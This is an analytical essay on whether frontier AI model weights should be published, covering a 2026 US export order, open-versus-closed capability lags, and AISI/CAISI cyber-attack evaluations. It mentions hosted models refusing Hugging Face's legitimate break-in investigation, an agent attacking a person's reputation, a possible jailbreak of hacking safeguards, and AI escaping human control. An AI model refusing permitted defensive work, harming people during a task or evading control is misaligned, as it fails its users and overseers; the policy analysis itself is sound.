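Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most capable model on the day it is ready. A small open model can sort private mail, and researchers can learn a lot from one that is a year old. Limiting concentrated power is the exception, because a company whose private models are always better keeps its advantage. The case for publishing is therefore very strong for most models, but for the few at the frontier it depends mainly on how much one fears the companies that would otherwise control them.

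### What the decision settles about autonomy

Withholding weights keeps dangerous skills away from people whom no later control would stop, and for this purpose the release decision is probably the most important lever. It has much less effect on how long ordinary people leave their agents unsupervised. Anthropic never published Claude's weights, yet thousands of people ran it day and night in OpenClaw, and the company intervened because of the computing cost. Someone who only wants an agent to watch a mailbox can already choose from many published models.

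The two questions are harder to separate at the frontier, because the skills that let an agent work alone for hours also make it a better hacker. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 improved greatly at long tasks, and that its hacking skill grew "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so the growth wasn't entirely accidental. A developer could leave out that practice and publish a model that is good at long office tasks but weaker at hacking. Nobody seems to have shown how much a developer can improve one skill without improving the other.

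## Does holding back one model change which agents people can run?

When a developer withholds its weights, people lose only the capabilities unique to the newest models, and only until another developer publishes the weights of a model that is about as good.

### What a release adds

The usual way to account for other developers is to assess a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and tools. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made the idea prominent in a 2024 paper, where they proposed comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search.

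The answer depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A downloadable model adds some risk even when a hosted model with the same skills is already available, because the hosted model's provider could ban an attacker.

On dri.es, Buytaert proposes a two-part test for governments considering whether to block a release. They should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or website. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparably systemic. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed that threshold, though he expected that one eventually would.

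Most of the harm that agents have done so far would fail the first part of the test. The attack on Shambaugh's reputation and the loss of Summer Yue's emails were far from catastrophic, so Buytaert would handle such cases through permissions and product rules.

The second part of the test has a weakness when several developers are equally far along. Suppose three companies are about to publish equally dangerous models. Blocking any one achieves nothing because the other two remain, so no single block passes the test, even though blocking all three would. A government that judges one model at a time could therefore let all three through, even if it had the power to stop them all.

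### The order of 12 June

Events in June 2026 give some evidence on the second part of the test. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were only days old. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking, and the US had never before applied export controls to an AI model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

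The order came in an unpublished letter, and its legal basis is uncertain. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but access to Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

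Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in two steps during the shutdown, so some accounts date the release to 13 June and others to 16 June. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got the model on 13 June, and the company published the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). The open release came four days after the order.

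The Commerce Department's order probably influenced how Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 more than it influenced the release itself. The Lawfare essay calls the model the market's reply to Washington and notes that Z.ai advertised access without borders. But it was already 13 June in Beijing when the department sent its letter, and no company can prepare such a model in a day. Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026), a vendor's blog post from launch day, already listed the weights for release the following week, though that doesn't prove that Z.ai had settled on the date before the order.

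GLM-5.2 was also not an equal replacement. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark, while Fable 5 scored 60. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports ratings of 1,587 for Fable 5 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2 on a test in which agents prepare business documents. By the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer GLM-5.2's document to Fable 5's about one time in seven. GLM-5.2 did beat Fable 5 on a test of fine-tuning other models, by 34.3% to 30.7%.

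Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, was rated 1,356 on the business documents. A customer who lost Fable 5 could therefore get a better office agent by staying with Anthropic than by switching to Z.ai. In hacking, which had worried the Commerce Department, GLM-5.2 was at the level of a closed model from February. The nearest available substitute for the two missing models was probably OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is also hosted.

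So the order made little difference to which ordinary agents people could run, but GLM-5.2 wasn't the main reason. Its advantage was that no government could switch it off. Willison found nine inference hosts offering it by 17 June, most for less than a third of the price of Claude Opus. At a G7 lunch that month, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. Nobody seems to have published how many customers left Anthropic during the three weeks, so it's hard to tell whether he was right.

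### How far behind are open models?

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 separate benchmarks. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only hacking.

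| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, combined index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
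| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI's average doesn't show how uncertain the scores for individual models are. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, a little above GPT-5 from August 2025. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model released the same week. An average over several months of releases is therefore more reliable than a lag calculated from one model's score.

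The LessWrong post directly measured the time from when a closed model first reached a given benchmark score to when an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later.

The longer lag on private questions suggests that some developers of open models train on public test questions or adjust their models to do well on them. If so, the lag in real work may be even longer. But testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

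These groups also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI found that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025, and the LessWrong post suggests it has been growing since January 2025. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, after being 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The overall gap and the hacking gap may really be moving in different directions, since a company can concentrate its training on one skill.

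AISI's shorter tasks covered 70 problems, with five attempts at each. Its longer test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the takeover would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than expected from its results on the short tasks, falling behind a seven-month-old Claude Sonnet model.

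Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if success is partly luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

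AISI warns that it tested only a few networks and that none had defenders. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

None of these measures shows how far behind open models are at working alone on ordinary jobs. The closest is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post points to METR's November 2025 result of 58 minutes for Kimi K2. That was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which would mean a lag of more than eight months. The result is old and covers only one model, but it suggests that catching up may be harder on unattended work than on short tasks.

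### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's next model, shortly before the company published its weights. The hardest test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the program, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 of the flaws on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The overall scores, which include partial progress, were closer. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

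Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. One success in ten would be poor for a company selling software, but an attacker who can leave the agent running may not mind nine failures if no one notices them. In the simulation, nobody was watching and failed attempts had no consequences.

The two institutes call their results preliminary. They also tested the American models with the companies' extra safeguards turned off. This was the right way to compare skill, but the public versions of those models refuse more requests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The practical gap for a criminal is therefore probably smaller than the test suggests.

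A wide gap in skill can also close quickly. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published a month after Kimi K3, did write complete attacks on Chrome in Anthropic's tests, nearly as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open-weight model came close in less than five months. AISI had said in July that it couldn't predict from its measured lag whether open models would match April's big jump. On this evidence one of them did, about as quickly as open models had caught up before.

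### What four months buys

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Its value depends on how quickly they can find flaws and get others to install the fixes.

Suppose 10,000 computers run a program with a serious flaw that only the newest closed model can find. Defenders get that model today and need a month to find the flaw and publish a fix. The owners of 500 computers never install it. Among the rest, the number without the fix halves every month after it is published. The table shows how many computers are still vulnerable when an open-weight model can also find the flaw.

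| Months until an open model can find the flaw | Computers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,688 |
| 5 | 1,094 |
| 7 | 648 |
| 10 | 519 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds more widely. One extra month protects almost 600 computers when the lag is four months, but only 74 when it is seven. If open models keep catching up with the frontier at hacking, a short delay by the leading open developer becomes more valuable. An eleven-day head start, like the one Z.ai gave its partners with GLM-5.3, would have ended before the fix existed.

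A restriction can also hurt defenders. The order of 12 June switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for them too. If the defenders in the example started three weeks late while the open model arrived on schedule, about 2,400 computers would still be vulnerable after four months instead of 1,688.

A longer delay doesn't protect the last 500 computers, and it helps less if attackers can learn from the fix. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash built its attack using only public information, so owners who are slow to install updates may be at risk before any open model can find new flaws by itself.

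### Does the lag limit the danger?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks holding back a model makes a difference, at least to the danger that AI systems escape human control. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years and will probably continue to. If the closed models are safe, people can use them and the extra months to prepare for a dangerous open model. He admits that this depends on companies learning to control their own models, which they can't yet do.

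He finds deliberate misuse more troubling, but still wouldn't ban open weights now, because he thinks governments rarely act before a disaster and usually overreact after a small one. He therefore expects the first serious wave of hacking to lead to a ban even if nobody campaigns for one. He thinks biological attacks will follow the same course, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A first attack that killed one or two people would cause a panic before anyone could kill thousands.

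The best objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that a small attack may not happen during the short period when AI makes attackers only slightly more effective. But he thinks attacks would become more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking attacks would alert people to the danger anyway.

Waiting has a further problem, because nobody can recall published weights. A ban after the first serious attack would stop the next release, but it would leave the model that made the attack possible on thousands of private machines. With a lag of four to seven months, an even more capable model may be public before a legislature holds its first hearing. A US ban would also not bind developers in China. Waiting is a reasonable bet for hacking, where people can repair much of the damage, but a worse one for biological attacks.

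### When defenders need an open model

An estimate of marginal risk is incomplete if it leaves out what defenders would lose. In the best-known case, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems in July 2026 after hosted models had blocked its investigation of the break-in. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites the episode as a reason not to ban Chinese open models.

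The refusals are understandable because investigating a break-in means reading the attacker's code and working out what it did, which a filter can misclassify as preparing an attack. Running the model locally also lets the victim avoid sending another company the records of the break-in, which may contain passwords and customers' data.

The case supports open weights less strongly than their advocates suggest. Companies that host models could give security teams access to versions with fewer refusals, as Anthropic does for approved organisations. But a victim may not yet be approved when an attack starts, and it can't wait a week. Companies could register their security teams in advance, though small ones probably wouldn't think of it until they needed access.

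Hugging Face also managed using a model that was much worse at hacking than the best closed ones. That suggests defenders don't always need the newest weights, and that delaying a release by a few months would often do them little harm. A delay might have mattered in this case, because GLM-5.2 had been public for less than a month when the attack began.

Closed models have helped defenders too. In *Model Panic*, R Street, an American think tank that opposes restricting open models, credits Mythos with finding hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, as well as flaws in widely used free software that had gone unnoticed for decades. R Street also asks whether limiting access to one provider's model controls the skill itself or only who can use it easily. The lag estimates suggest that it controls the skill for some months, which can be long enough to fix a browser that updates itself but not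 every old server in a hospital.

### Who could hold back together

Holding back works better if all developers near the frontier do it, and two governments could make that happen. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". Published weights have not been one of them. A US rule from January 2025 restricted the export of advanced models' weights but exempted published weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that this gave countries under the rule a reason to favour open models. The US government withdrew the rule that May.

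Controls could also apply before a model is released. Khawam has proposed gradually tougher sanctions on Chinese companies that use distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. If these worked, Chinese open models would fall further behind. Another essay in Lawfare argues that such measures restrict what Chinese companies can obtain but do not change their reasons for publishing, while Chinese cities compete to reward AI development. A company can also learn a lot from American models through accounts that are hard to trace.

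A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would be even less effective against attackers, who would ignore it. The Atlantic Council article raises the question of how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to an altered version hosted in Europe. Start-ups that build products on these models would be the most likely to obey.

China has more influence over open weights than the United States does. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Chinese companies supply practically all the world's up-to-date open language models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government could stop these companies from publishing weights at any time, and must therefore have accepted the risk of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Publishing brings the companies users,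 investment and prestige, and it suits those that lack the chips to serve all their customers themselves.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, since the state already watches the platforms where they would have to reach people. He thinks hacking against Chinese interests might change it. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi praised openness but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China had not decided how to balance openness with control.

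There were already signs of a change. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai shortly before the speech to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging system in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. This system resembles the tiers that Toh and Jain propose, but the Chinese government has the power to impose it on most of the companies concerned.

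On 16 October, the Chinese government published draft export controls that would require a licence to export the weights of advanced models. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an article from the same month, CNAS reads the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it met any of these conditions:

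- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights)
- it ranks among the world's ten best in public evaluations, on any of several measures

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and that only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. Z.ai's models are well below both. The third condition could still cover them, since GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world on a web development leaderboard when it came out. But leaderboards rank models differently, and the draft doesn't specify which ones count.

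The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. ChinaTalk also argues that the controls on frontier models serve mainly to protect Chinese companies' trade secrets. If so, officials might license a dangerous model that reveals little of commercial value and hold back a harmless one with a clever design. The controls would still address some American concerns about hacking, though that would not be their main purpose.

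*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, by Shivam, reports that the Chinese ministry says its draft controls would not cover access to models through APIs, websites and apps. The American order of 12 June, by contrast, cut foreigners off from models on Anthropic's servers. The public could comment on the Chinese draft until 15 November.

Under such a rule, a bookseller in Ohio could still connect OpenClaw to the newest Chinese model and leave it working all night. But the model would stay on its developer's servers, so the company or the Chinese government could cut off his access. Anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 could keep running it without permission from either.
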